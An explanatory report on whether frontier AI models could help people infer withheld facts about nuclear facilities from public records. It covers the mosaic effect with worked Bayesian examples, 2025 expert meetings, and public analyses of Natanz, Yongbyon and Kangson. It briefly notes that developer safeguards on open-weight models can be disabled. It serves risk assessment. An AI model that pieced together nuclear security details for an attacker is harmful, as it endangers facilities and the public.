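# Inferring sensitive facts about nuclear facilities from public information with AI

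## What it means to infer a protected fact from public ones

A nuclear facility is a site, including its buildings and equipment, where people produce, process, use, handle, store or dispose of nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international guidance on protecting these sites, lists examples in its glossary (IAEA, 2022): power stations, research reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make fuel from it, storage sites and reprocessing plants for used fuel, and sites that treat or hold radioactive waste. The wider term "associated facility" also covers any other licensed site with significant amounts of radioactive material.

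Operators and governments publish a great deal about nuclear facilities and withhold the rest. Inferring a protected fact means working out something they have withheld, using only information that they or others have published. Analysts outside government have done this by hand for decades. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, can now combine information from large numbers of documents. Since 2025, nuclear security specialists and AI companies have met to discuss whether this lets people infer protected facts they could not have worked out alone. No one appears to have published a direct test of this.

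### Why some facts are public

A government that licenses a reactor has to show that someone competent checked the design, and engineers outside the operating company can only find mistakes in a design they can read. People who live nearby want to know what the plant will discharge, how it would withstand an earthquake and what they should do in an accident. In many countries they can formally object before construction starts. All of this produces documents. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), mentions licensing applications, environmental and siting studies, and legal proceedings among the sources of the public record.

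Disclosure laws also add to the public information about nuclear facilities, as the IAEA discusses in its draft guide for governments, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025). Some states let any member of the public request official records, with exemptions only for specified subjects such as national defence or security systems. In a number of these states, a classification stamp does not automatically exempt a document. Environmental legislation can also compel publication. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a summary of a panel held in December 2025, reports that the nuclear sector differs from other critical infrastructure in the amount of public information that an AI model could help someone process. Specialists call material that anyone may lawfully obtain open-source information, a term unrelated to open-source software.

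Operators and regulators withhold what the IAEA calls sensitive information, meaning information whose disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. The clearest example is a site's security plan, which would show a thief what protections are in place. Other examples are threat assessments, plans for responding to an attack and the details of nuclear shipments. Non-public facts are a broader category. They include any true statement about a facility that its owner or the state has not released, and many are harmless.

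Deciding which facts to protect takes judgement. The IAEA warns that classifying too much burdens operators with expense and conflicts with transparency policies, while classifying too little leaves sensitive information exposed. Secrecy can even make a plant less safe if engineers do not receive design information they need. The person deciding may also misjudge how sensitive a fact is, since control system settings that look like routine paperwork to an operator may be valuable to somebody planning harm.

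Officials can relax a restriction at any time, but the IAEA acknowledges that tightening one may be impossible or pointless once copies have spread. This matters more now than it did when officials released much of the record. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, suggests in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that openness may have carried less risk when people had to request records and then combine them by hand.

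### Layers of protection

Competent designers don't rely on secrecy alone. Under *defence in depth*, a facility surrounds each target with several independent layers of physical and digital protection, so an intruder who defeats one layer still faces the others. Some layers detect the intruder, and others cause delay so that a response force has time to arrive. Under the *graded approach*, targets whose loss would do the most harm, such as material usable in a weapon, get the strictest protection, and the rest get lighter measures. The IAEA also applies grading to information, with stricter labels and handling for information whose disclosure could do more harm. Nuclear safety engineers have a more elaborate version of defence in depth, with five defined levels. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, a conference paper, argues that adding redundancy to individual security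 functions falls well short of that version, and proposes a five-level scheme for security too.

These layers limit how much a correct inference helps an attacker, who still has to get past guards and barriers that do not depend on the protected fact staying secret. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known involved insiders, who had authorised access as well as knowledge. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that defence in depth and the graded approach work partly by limiting what malicious people can learn about how a specific site is secured.

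### The mosaic effect

The *mosaic effect*, a term from intelligence analysis, occurs when items that are harmless separately reveal a sensitive fact in combination. In its draft guide, the IAEA asks governments to allow for this effect when they classify information, because a collection of non-sensitive documents could become sensitive if the relationship between them gives an adversary additional context. A reader with enough pieces can sometimes infer context that nobody supplied. Lawyers use the term "classification by compilation" when a government classifies a collection because it reveals something that its unclassified parts do not.

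The mosaic metaphor covers two operations. In *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a paper for an IAEA conference, StJohn-Green and a colleague distinguish aggregation, the gathering of many pieces of information, from inference, the mental leap from those pieces to a model of the thing itself. Aggregation fails when a piece is missing or the collector overlooks it. Inference can fail even when the collector has every piece, because more than one model may fit them.

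StJohn-Green criticizes the traditional practice of protecting a secret as if it were a physical object. Officials mark the document, lock it in a safe and consider the secret protected as long as the document stays there. These measures do not stop or detect someone who reconstructs the contents from other sources.

### Finding, recalling and deriving

Suppose a brewery's owners won't tell anyone whether it runs a night shift, but an AI model, when asked, correctly says that it does. The model could have arrived at this answer in several ways, though people often call any such reply an inference.

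The model may have *found* the fact. A local newspaper printed the shift hours two years ago, and the model found the article by searching the web. The owners would have preferred to keep the hours private, but they were already public, and a patient person with a search engine could have found them. Because the reply has a source, the person asking can open the article, see who wrote it and check the date. The owners can ask the newspaper to take it down.

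The model may have *recalled* the fact, answering without a search because the article was in its training data, the text from which it learned. There may then be no source to check. The model may have confused this brewery with another, or learned the hours from an article that was already old. Taking the page off the web does not change a model that has already learned from it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, its developer cannot correct the copies that other people hold.

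Or the model may have *derived* the fact, which is the only one of these routes that involves the mosaic effect. Nobody wrote that the brewery runs a night shift. The model inferred this from a job advertisement, a neighbour's letter to the council and a change in the bus timetable. The owners have nothing to take down, since each item is harmless on its own and belongs to somebody else. The person asking can check the three items but has no document that confirms the conclusion.

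A model's reply reads the same whether it found a fact, recalled it, inferred it or guessed it. This is a particular problem for redaction, the removal of passages from a document before its release. Case Lackner and Kara include "filling in" redactions among the things a frontier model might help someone do. Suppose the town council releases an inspection report on the brewery with the working hours blacked out, and a model supplies ten at night to six in the morning. It may have found those hours elsewhere, recalled them, worked them out from the rest of the report, or guessed the most common night shift. If it worked them out from the report, the council redacted badly, but if it guessed, the council did nothing wrong and the person asking has learned very little.

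Measuring inference requires separating these routes, and three quantities help. Suppose a tester who knows the brewery well writes 20 questions about it. The *leakage rate* is the share of questions whose answers the public record states or entails, say 8 of the 20, or 40%. *Reading accuracy* is the share of those 8 that a reader, human or machine, answers correctly. If a model gets 6 right, its reading accuracy is 75%. *Lucky guessing* means correctly answering questions that the public record does not answer. If the model does this for 3 of the other 12, its total is 9 out of 20, and a third of its correct answers came from lucky guessing. A better model could raise reading accuracy to 100%, adding two correct answers, but it could not raise the leakage rate, which depends on what people have published.

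### What a frontier model adds

A determined person could do all of this without a computer, given time. But Case Lackner and Kara explain that the public record on civil nuclear facilities is so large, detailed and technical that most would-be attackers lack the time or training to draw useful conclusions from it unaided. The AI and nuclear specialists they consulted generally thought the main risk was that a model could collect this material quickly and make sense of it.

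The first factors are volume and speed, which save effort and also make more searches worthwhile. Someone who needs a month to read an archive will do so only with good reason to think it holds the answer. If reading it takes an hour, it becomes worth searching without such a reason, and the search may turn up a clue that went unread for twenty years because nobody had a reason to look.

A model's breadth of knowledge matters as much as its speed. The relevant documents may be in Finnish and French and assume knowledge of geology and contract law. Few people can follow all four, and a team that can is expensive to assemble. A frontier model can follow each well enough to identify when two documents by unconnected authors concern the same thing. Many models also accept images, so they can match a written description to a photograph of what it describes.

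AI models can also be persistent when they work as *agents*, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. Like a human investigator, an agent searches, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again. It can also make an investigator's mistakes. If it settles early on a mistaken idea, it will look for support for that idea in later searches, and in a large enough archive it will usually find some.

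Security specialists care more about *uplift* than about how impressive this looks. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with working without it. A model may save an experienced analyst a few weeks, and it may let a newcomer reach a conclusion that was previously out of reach, though a newcomer is also least able to notice if that conclusion is wrong. Some of the experts who spoke to Case Lackner and Kara were unsure how much uplift the newest models provide, because computers could already sift large amounts of data rapidly before those models existed. Models that read quickly also don't necessarily read correctly. Researchers have measured how well language models infer unstated facts, but mostly on subjects far from nuclear security.

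AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse certain requests and by monitoring how people use them. They call these measures safeguards, but in nuclear affairs the word already means the IAEA's checks that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. The companies' measures are therefore called *developer safeguards* here, and the IAEA's checks *IAEA safeguards*.

### The night shift in numbers

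The brewery example is simple enough that, if we invent some numbers, we can calculate exactly how sure to be of a derived fact.

Suppose one brewery in ten of this size runs a night shift. Before we look at any evidence, the probability that this brewery runs one is 10%, or odds of 1:9. The job advertisement mentions late work, the neighbour's letter complains of noise after midnight, and the bus company has added a late stop outside the gate. Each of these clues could have an innocent explanation. Suppose each kind of clue appears at 60% of breweries with a night shift and 20% of those without one. Each clue is then three times as likely if the brewery has a night shift.

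Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent clue multiplies the odds by that factor of three. Clues are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the shift exists, seeing one clue does not change how likely the others are.

| Independent clues | Odds that the night shift exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:9 | 10% |
| One | 3:9 | 25% |
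| Two | 9:9 | 50% |
| Three | 27:9, or 3:1 | 75% |

Together, three weak clues, each unpersuasive alone, make the night shift three times as likely to exist as not. This is a numerical example of the mosaic effect, and it shows why the worry about nuclear records is reasonable in principle.

The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer if a reader counts clues from one source separately. Suppose the brewery once put out a press release promising "longer hours". The recruitment agency copied the phrase into its advertisement. The neighbour read it and wrote to the council about noise she expected but had not heard. The bus company read it and added the stop. All three documents derive from the press release, so they count as one clue. The odds are 3:9, or a probability of 25%, so the night shift probably does not exist. A reader who counted three clues would have wrongly said 75%, even though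 all the documents were genuine. This mistake is easy to make with nuclear records, because an applicant's own description of a plant can pass into an environmental study, then a regulator's review, and then the newspapers.

The starting figure, usually called the *base rate*, matters just as much. If only one brewery in a hundred ran a night shift, the odds would begin at 1:99, and three independent clues would bring them to 27:99, a probability of about 21%, so the conclusion flips even though the clues are just as good as before. There may be no good way to estimate the base rate for an unusual feature of an unusual kind of building. Somebody who knows that the same company's other breweries all work nights can start from much higher odds, but that knowledge comes from outside the documents.

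Reporting only the traces that a search found also distorts the estimate. If an agent looks for five kinds of trace, finds three and mentions only those, it leaves out the evidence from the two it did not find. Breweries with a night shift lack a given trace 40% of the time and breweries without one lack it 80% of the time, so each miss halves the odds of a night shift. Two misses lower the odds from 3:1 to 3:4, or a probability of 43%. An agent that runs hundreds of searches and summarises the interesting results can make this error on a large scale, and its user would never see the misses.

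An inference can also be out of date. The brewery may have dropped its night shift last spring. All three clues were true when they were written, and no later document corrects them, because starting a shift means hiring people and disturbing the neighbours, which can leave records, while ending one may leave none. Nuclear facilities operate for decades and change over that time, so an old record can be authentic and detailed but wrong about the present.

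The owners of a secret may also plant false clues. A brewery that suspects a rival of reading its job advertisements can advertise for night staff it does not intend to hire. If breweries without a night shift place such advertisements as often as breweries with one, the clue leaves the odds unchanged. If they place them more often, the clue is evidence against a night shift, and a reader who still treats it as support ends up further from the truth than one who ignored it. The IAEA drafters worry about the reverse, attackers who alter information to mislead the people and machines that run a facility.

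One can check an inference about the brewery by standing outside the gate at two in the morning. A protected fact about a nuclear facility can't be checked this way, because the people who could confirm it will not, and going to look means approaching a site whose security is meant to detect such visits. Whoever relies on the inference therefore has to act on a probability that may be miscalculated, and never learns how often such probabilities turn out right. Testing AI models is difficult for the same reason, since scoring their inferences requires the true answers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that much of the critical information about nuclear security is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI developers to design a realistic test.

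## What nuclear security experts and AI developers judge the risk to be

No one has published a test of this risk, so the most direct evidence is what specialists think. The fullest account of their views comes from meetings in 2025 between nuclear security experts and frontier AI developers.

### The meetings of 2025

The VCDNP, a non-governmental organisation that Austria's foreign ministry and a Californian research centre set up in 2010, organised the meetings with the Frontier Model Forum. Case Lackner, a former IAEA nuclear security officer, wrote the resulting report with Kara. They write that AI companies and nuclear specialists had previously had little contact. AI companies had worked on stopping models from helping people make biological weapons, but had paid less attention to nuclear weapons, perhaps because progress seemed to require classified knowledge. Case Lackner and Kara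 argue that the two groups could avoid discussing weapon design by focusing on the security of the facilities where states keep nuclear material, since getting hold of that material is the main obstacle for a terrorist group.

AI industry representatives and nuclear security experts met online in July and October 2025, and the organisers also consulted experts individually and in groups. On 2 December, the VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion, with speakers from the Forum, the IAEA, INTERPOL and the Austrian Institute of Technology. The December events followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what was said but not who said it.

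The discussions addressed three questions. Which capabilities of frontier models would most help someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility? What is needed to assess this risk beyond what neighbouring fields, such as cybersecurity, already provide? Which countermeasures would work best, and who could put them in place?

The organisers considered only the most serious outcomes. For theft, this meant Category I material, which could lead most directly to an improvised nuclear weapon. For sabotage, it meant a release of radiation above a level that each state sets, generally one high enough to harm people beyond the site boundary. They left out sites that hold other highly radioactive material and attacks on the AI systems that facilities use.

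The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops. Case Lackner and Kara state that the findings are their own. Their report describes Kara as an AI safety researcher, and the VCDNP listed Kara among the December speakers as AI safety manager at the Forum.

### An accelerant

The participants worried most about public records being combined. Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and execution. The participants generally expected models to help more with choosing a target and planning, which consist largely of gathering and processing information, than with execution. They thought models would probably speed up what attackers can already do and were less likely to supply entirely new methods. At the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still need to get inside.

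The Frontier Model Forum came to much the same view in its update of 30 January 2026, saying that frontier AI could accelerate existing threats. It identified three AI abilities that could in theory weaken the obstacles attackers face: combining information, planning, and deceiving people or systems. Each depends on finding and combining information about facilities and their staff. The Forum added that these abilities also matter for other critical infrastructure and that its findings were preliminary.

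A faster version of an old threat is easier to prepare for than a new one, because guards and engineers already know what they are defending against. But it can still undermine official assumptions about attackers. Many states describe the capabilities of the attackers a facility must withstand in a document called a *design basis threat*. If its drafters assumed that a small group could not work through a large technical archive, AI could make that assumption false even if no one invents a new method of attack.

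### Whether the help is new

Earlier work at the VCDNP supports the experts at the meetings who were unsure how much the newest models add to older ways of sifting data. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) warned that language models might reach security-sensitive conclusions from public information, but described this as adding to a risk that search engines already posed. They cited a 2015 warning about search engines from the London think tank Chatham House.

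One reply is that a search engine returns documents, which someone still has to read, understand and piece together. Most would-be attackers find that hard, but a state intelligence service already employs people who can do it, and a rich enough group could hire some. How much a model adds therefore depends on who uses it.

Suppose a thief wants a brewery's recipe book, which the owners keep in a vault. The thief has to learn when the building is empty and then get into the vault, and an AI model helps only with the first step.

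| Thief | Learns the hours without AI | Learns the hours with AI | Gets into the vault | Succeeds without AI | Succeeds with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 40% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Professional | 80% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The model makes the novice 20 times as likely to succeed, but the novice's chance is still only 0.4%. It raises the professional's chance by an eighth, from 8% to 9%, which is a larger gain in percentage points. Novices will therefore account for most of the additional thefts if there are ten of them for every professional, but not if there are two.

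An expert who says that AI greatly increases a novice's abilities and an expert who says that it changes little for a serious attacker can both be right. Settling which effect matters more for nuclear facilities would require estimates of how much AI helps each group and some idea of how many people in each might try. The published accounts of the meetings contain neither.

The table also assumes that the model gives the right answer. Case Lackner and Zarka thought false answers would reduce the risk, since a model that confidently states a wrong conclusion could mislead an attacker who trusts it. They cited a public ranking in which models' rates of false statements ranged from about 1% to about 30% in April 2025, and noted that the rates were falling. That ranking measures how often a model adds unsupported statements when it summarises a text it has been given, so it is a poor guide to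 how often a model would be wrong when it infers a fact that no text states.

These judgements also become outdated quickly, because much stronger models have replaced the ones participants discussed in 2025. Case Lackner and Kara note that novel risks may emerge as models gain new capabilities. It was reasonable to doubt uplift in 2025, but anyone who doubts it now would have to make the case again for current models.

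### Material, knowledge and guards

In the brewery example, the vault keeps the novice's chance of success low. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument about nuclear facilities. It holds that, unlike biosecurity and cybersecurity, the nuclear field has physical barriers and mature security systems that substantially reduce the risk from AI. In its view, an attacker is limited mainly by access to high-quality nuclear material and less by a lack of dangerous knowledge. The Forum also finds it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful on its own, as some knowledge in biology or chemistry is. It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening security at the facilities may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

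Much of this is persuasive, since a model cannot carry anything into or out of a facility. But the argument is strongest for knowledge of how weapons work. Knowledge of how a particular site is protected bears directly on access, which the Forum calls the bottleneck, and the Forum accepts that secrecy about sites helps make their protection effective. The argument about material also applies only to theft, since a saboteur does not need to take anything away. However, the Forum notes that sabotage on the scale it considers still requires access to critical systems within the facility.

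If security at the facilities matters most, most of the work falls to their operators and regulators, which suits AI companies. Case Lackner and Kara also conclude that the responsibility will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community, because people can disable the developer safeguards on open-weight models and some developers may never install any. That reason holds regardless of who paid for the workshops. Case Lackner and Kara still want AI developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public information, and they want states to discuss how much to publish about their facilities.

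### What 2026 added

Most of what organisations published on AI and nuclear security in 2026 concerned cyberattacks. Mara Zarka, who wrote the earlier report with Case Lackner, spoke at an IAEA conference on computer security in May. She said that commercial AI could make attacks on nuclear facilities more feasible and potentially more dangerous, and that defenders could use AI too (VCDNP, 2026).

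In a paper at the same conference, StJohn-Green and a colleague made the stronger claim that frontier AI "has demonstrated the ability to infer missing context" and so find sensitive information. They gave inferences about a nuclear facility as their example, citing Case Lackner and Kara's report. That report describes no demonstration, only what experts thought a model might be able to do. Within five months, the conference paper had presented this possibility as a demonstrated ability, so it is not further evidence that AI can do this.

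VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a two-day workshop it held in June on AI and cybersecurity in the nuclear sector. Participants feared that regulators were falling behind AI developers, and that nuclear security professionals were falling behind their adversaries in using AI. They said the nuclear sector is set apart by the severity of an incident, public perceptions of risk, and the complexity of the supply chain and the engineering. Unlike the December panel, they did not list the amount of public information, probably because of the workshop's subject, so the workshop adds little on inference from public records. Another VCDNP workshop, in October, examined how people's interactions with AI shape the risk from insiders.

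Governments have also concentrated on cyberattacks. In its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Milmo, 2026, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*). This infrastructure includes energy, transport, food, health and finance, and the forecast does not single out nuclear sites. The 2026 National Risk Register, the British government's public summary of the risks that ministers consider most serious, includes AI-enhanced cyberattacks on civil nuclear power plants among its 95 risks (Pashby, 2026, *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*).

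No government or international body appears to have published an assessment of how much AI raises the risk of someone inferring protected nuclear facts. Two international documents come close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of risks from general-purpose AI, discusses mainly biological and chemical weapons in its coverage of weapons. The IAEA draft guide covers the mosaic effect only as a classification issue and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to exploit it.

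### How far to trust the experts

The cyber security centre's forecast gives a likelihood and a date, so readers can check in 2028 whether it came true. The VCDNP report and the Forum's update say what AI models *might* or *could* do, and no event in the next few years would prove such statements wrong. The experts may have had good reason to avoid false precision, but this limits what readers can conclude from their work.

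The organisers asked which AI capabilities posed the most risk, so the answers rank the capabilities without showing how large any of the risks is. Participants could have ranked the combining of public data first while thinking the danger slight. The published accounts also don't show how far opinions differed. If half of a group thought that AI raised the risk by 1% and the other half thought that it doubled the risk, a summary could truthfully state that the group considered AI an accelerant. Organisers could have asked each participant for a private estimate and published the range without names, which would have respected confidentiality and shown how much participants agreed.

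Case Lackner and Kara acknowledge that few people are expert in both nuclear security and frontier AI. In a joint meeting, nuclear specialists know which facts would help an attacker but depend on AI companies to tell them what models can do, while the companies depend on the specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a facility is right or useful. The experts also get little feedback on their judgements, because serious attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, and even after one, investigators might not find out whether an AI model had helped.

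Participants also had interests at stake. AI companies have a commercial reason to play down the dangers of their products, so the Forum's admission that models could weaken long-standing protections deserves more weight than its reassurance about physical barriers. Nuclear security professionals may gain funding and attention from a new threat. The VCDNP's January 2025 workshop, which the Canadian government funded, provides one check on the Forum's influence. It brought together 23 experts from several continents, working in industry, regulation, national laboratories and academia. Case Lackner and Zarka drew on it to conclude that AI models mainly "upgrade" existing kinds of attack. The Forum-funded meetings reached a similar conclusion later that year, which makes it less likely that the Forum's money determined the result. But the VCDNP ran both projects and Case Lackner co-wrote both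 reports, so the findings are not independent.

The strongest reason to take the experts seriously is that some of them probably know things they cannot publish. Nuclear specialists may have seen real threat assessments and know which protected facts matter. Outsiders cannot tell which published judgements rest on such knowledge and which rest on general impressions of AI.

A company could have run a convincing test and kept the result private, whether the models did well or badly, so the lack of published tests does not show that none have been run. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, through which its member companies work on nuclear risks, releases material only after expert review, because publications on the subject could themselves be hazardous.

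## Facilities that people have analysed from public sources

In four cases that have been public for years, arms control analysts tried to work out, without language models, what a government was hiding about its nuclear programme. Outsiders can trace each inference from the first clue to the evidence that later supported or refuted it. The analysts wanted to know what a state was building, how much of it, and whether it was running, not how a site was guarded. We can therefore learn more from these cases about how much can be inferred from public evidence than about security plans.

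### A control-room screen at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and weapons need. One centrifuge achieves little, so engineers connect many of them into a *cascade*, which is divided into groups called stages. The centrifuges in a stage work side by side, and each stage passes its gas to the next. The shape of Iran's cascades, meaning the number of centrifuges in each stage, was not public.

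Outsiders knew that a first-generation Iranian cascade held 164 centrifuges, and Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had revealed that it had 15 stages. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University used these figures to calculate the cascade's approximate shape.

On 8 April 2008 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad toured the plant, and his office published almost fifty photographs. Specialists studied them immediately. In *IR-2s on Display*, an arms control blog post, Jeffrey Lewis (2008) judged that a rotor casing Ahmadinejad was holding was about a third of his height, which roughly fitted an earlier estimate of 50 centimetres. Lewis was much less sure about a second object, had no picture to compare it with, and asked readers for help.

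Another photograph showed the president looking at the control-room screens. In 2011 Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, pointed out that one screen displayed each centrifuge as a dot, with markings of varying width below the dots. He took each marking to be one stage, with its width giving the number of centrifuges. The website's address, printed across the picture, covered part of the row, and he filled in the hidden stage from the pattern of its neighbours. The result matched a grouping he already had from separate technical evidence. The match was unlikely to be a coincidence, but having that grouping beforehand also meant he knew what to look for.

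In February 2012 Iranian television broadcast clips from Natanz in which the screens had red lines between the stages, like the ones Langner had drawn on the 2008 photograph to explain it. The clips confirmed how to read the display but not the 2008 numbers, because they showed newer cascades, one of them with more centrifuges and more stages than the old design. They also showed that Iran kept changing the design, so it would have been wrong to assume in 2012 that every cascade still had the 2008 shape.

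Iranian officials put the information online themselves, presumably without realising what the screen revealed, so there was little need to piece it together from scattered documents. It stayed there for about three years before Langner explained it, because few people knew enough about cascades to interpret the dots on the screen. A model that could examine every published photograph with a specialist's knowledge might shorten such a delay, which is close to what worried the experts who met in 2025.

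### When the Yongbyon reactor was running

North Korea makes plutonium for weapons in a small reactor at its Yongbyon complex. Analysts want to know when the reactor runs because that determines how much plutonium its fuel contains. IAEA inspectors were at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002 and again from July 2007 to April 2009, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). North Korea has not let them back since. The agency now relies on satellite images and open sources, as private analysts do.

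Reactors suit this kind of analysis because they have to get rid of heat. The Yongbyon reactor discharges cooling water into a river and has often given off visible steam. In its 2020 report, the IAEA noted that it had seen neither steam nor cooling water discharge, and called it "almost certain" that the reactor had been shut down since early December 2018. The agency could not tell whether the operators had removed the used fuel.

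Outside analysts have used satellite images to judge whether the reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea, was running. In March and April 2021 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined thermal satellite images and found strong indications that the reactor was off. 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, then reported in *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) that an image from 25 August showed cooling water. It concluded that the reactor had probably restarted, as the IAEA had just reported, although the generator building was not giving off steam, a usual sign of operation. CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Yongbyon* reached the same conclusion from warm water in three images taken that autumn.

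In January 2025, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reported that the reactor was running again after a three-month pause. That September, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi (2025), said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that it was probably in its seventh operating cycle and that signs of plutonium extraction from the sixth cycle's fuel had appeared since late January. These reports are also consistent with each other, since a pause of several months would be expected if the operators were changing the fuel between cycles.

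The agreement between the IAEA and private analysts is limited confirmation, because both watch the same river. If North Korea found a way to run the reactor without a visible discharge, both would probably miss it. Private analysts have also often known the IAEA's conclusion before publishing their own. 38 North published its August 2021 reading after the IAEA's report, and *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) presents images of a neighbouring reactor alongside a statement that Grossi had made the month before. The IAEA does have one advantage, the knowledge of inspectors who have worked inside the complex.

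CSIS also made a more systematic comparison, checking heat images of Yongbyon for each month from January 2022 to March 2024 against what was already known about operations there. It found no false positives, meaning no strong heat signal at a time when nothing was operating. It did find false negatives, when reported activity produced only a weak signal. CSIS explained that the shape of the valley and the heat-absorbing roofs can mask or exaggerate the readings. These results suggest that a strong signal is good evidence that something is running, but a weak signal is poor evidence that everything is off. However, knowledge of the operations also came largely from remote observation, so CSIS had no definitive record to check the images against.

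A facility's owner can also change the traces that analysts rely on. North Korea renovated the outside of the reactor building in the summer of 2025, and Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that its surface has since looked colder than its surroundings, although cooling water shows that the reactor is running. The outlet thinks the most likely explanation is insulating cladding, perhaps installed to defeat thermal monitoring. An analyst who relied only on the building's heat would now conclude that the reactor had stopped.

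No one with access has confirmed any of the dates. The outside estimates are probably right about the long periods, because a running reactor is hard to hide, but they are less reliable for short ones. In its 2024 report, the IAEA counted eleven shutdowns of a few days each in a single year, and an analyst with only an occasional clear image could easily miss most of them.

### What Kangson is for

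Enrichment plants are much harder to recognise from above than reactors. In May 2018 David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, publicly named a suspected secret enrichment plant in North Korea. Albright (2018) writes in *Revisiting Kangsong* that the tip came from a defector who had worked near the site but not in it, and that South Korea had passed it to allied governments without judging whether it was true. Albright did not know exactly where the plant was.

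The next month *The Washington Post* spelled the name Kangson. Lewis and a team at the Middlebury Institute in California recognised this as an old name for the town of Chollima, near Pyongyang, and examined the large facilities there. State media had shown the country's leaders visiting all but one of them. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) reported the remaining site. Its evidence included a perimeter wall, monuments like those that often mark a leader's visit, regular truck traffic, and a main roof that stayed free of snow in eight winter images, which suggested heat inside. Construction began around the time North Korea was getting serious about enrichment.

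An unnamed American official told The Diplomat that this was the site US intelligence called Kangson. The official's statement was good confirmation of the location, but it showed only that American agencies believed enrichment took place inside, and gave no reasons. The article stated as fact that the building was an enrichment plant, although it quoted Lewis, who said that the team could not say "whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant". The Middlebury Institute itself called the plant "suspected".

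38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) soon found little tangible evidence for the claim. In October Albright listed features that did not fit a centrifuge plant. The Diplomat had treated the trucks as supporting evidence, but Albright thought there were too many, since a centrifuge plant that runs well needs few deliveries. The building also seemed to lack the cooling units that keep centrifuges at a steady temperature in summer. Some intelligence officials believed it held 12,000 centrifuges, but Albright calculated that a single floor of that size would hold about 6,000 at most, so their figure required two floors of delicate machines, an odd choice for a country's first plant. Albright thought each anomaly had a possible explanation and still called the site a reasonable candidate.

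Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made the most thorough case against the enrichment claim in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). Heinonen argued that the building looked more like a workshop for making centrifuge parts. Governments that watched the site had reported none of the uranium deliveries that a working plant would need, and monuments are common at North Korean factories of all kinds. Much of the dispute was about how often an ordinary North Korean arms factory has a wall, a monument and a warm roof. Heinonen concluded that only an inspection could settle the matter.

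The IAEA was slow to call Kangson an enrichment plant. In August 2018 it described the building as "not inconsistent" with one, which Albright read as a weak endorsement, and it still used the word "if" in its 2020 report. As late as August 2024 it said only that Kangson shared characteristics with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Then, on 13 September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges. Middlebury researchers and NK Pro, a news service, compared them with satellite images and concluded that the place was probably Kangson (*North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*, NK Pro, 2024). By early 2025 Grossi was speaking of "the uranium enrichment plants at Kangson and Yongbyon", as reported by The Korea Herald, a change probably due more to the photographs than to six years of argument over roofs and windows.

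Some sceptics remained unconvinced, and their record since then is poor. When North Korea added an annex to the main building in 2024, 38 North judged from the partitions that the new rooms suited storage or offices, not centrifuges (*Construction at North Korea’s Kangson Facility*, 2024). Heinonen made the same point in RFA's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024). But the IAEA reported on 28 August 2026 that an enrichment facility in that annex appeared to have begun operating in January, according to Reuters' *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*. The report also described a new building at Yongbyon where official photographs indicate centrifuges on two floors, the arrangement that had seemed odd at Kangson.

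The 2018 identification therefore looks right, though there are still no inspectors in the country, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) noted in November. The sceptics may also have been right at the time. Albright had raised the possibility that North Korea built the facility for another purpose and converted it later, as it did with an old fuel plant at Yongbyon. The building could have made parts in 2018 and been converted to enrich uranium by 2026, and outsiders have no way to date such a change.

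### Three thousand warheads

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon strategist, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most specialists put the number at a few hundred. Karber and a group of students had spent three years studying the tunnels that China's missile force had dug. According to Vice, they translated hundreds of documents and searched satellite images. The tunnels were real and apparently thousands of miles long, and Karber asked why China would need so many for such a small arsenal.

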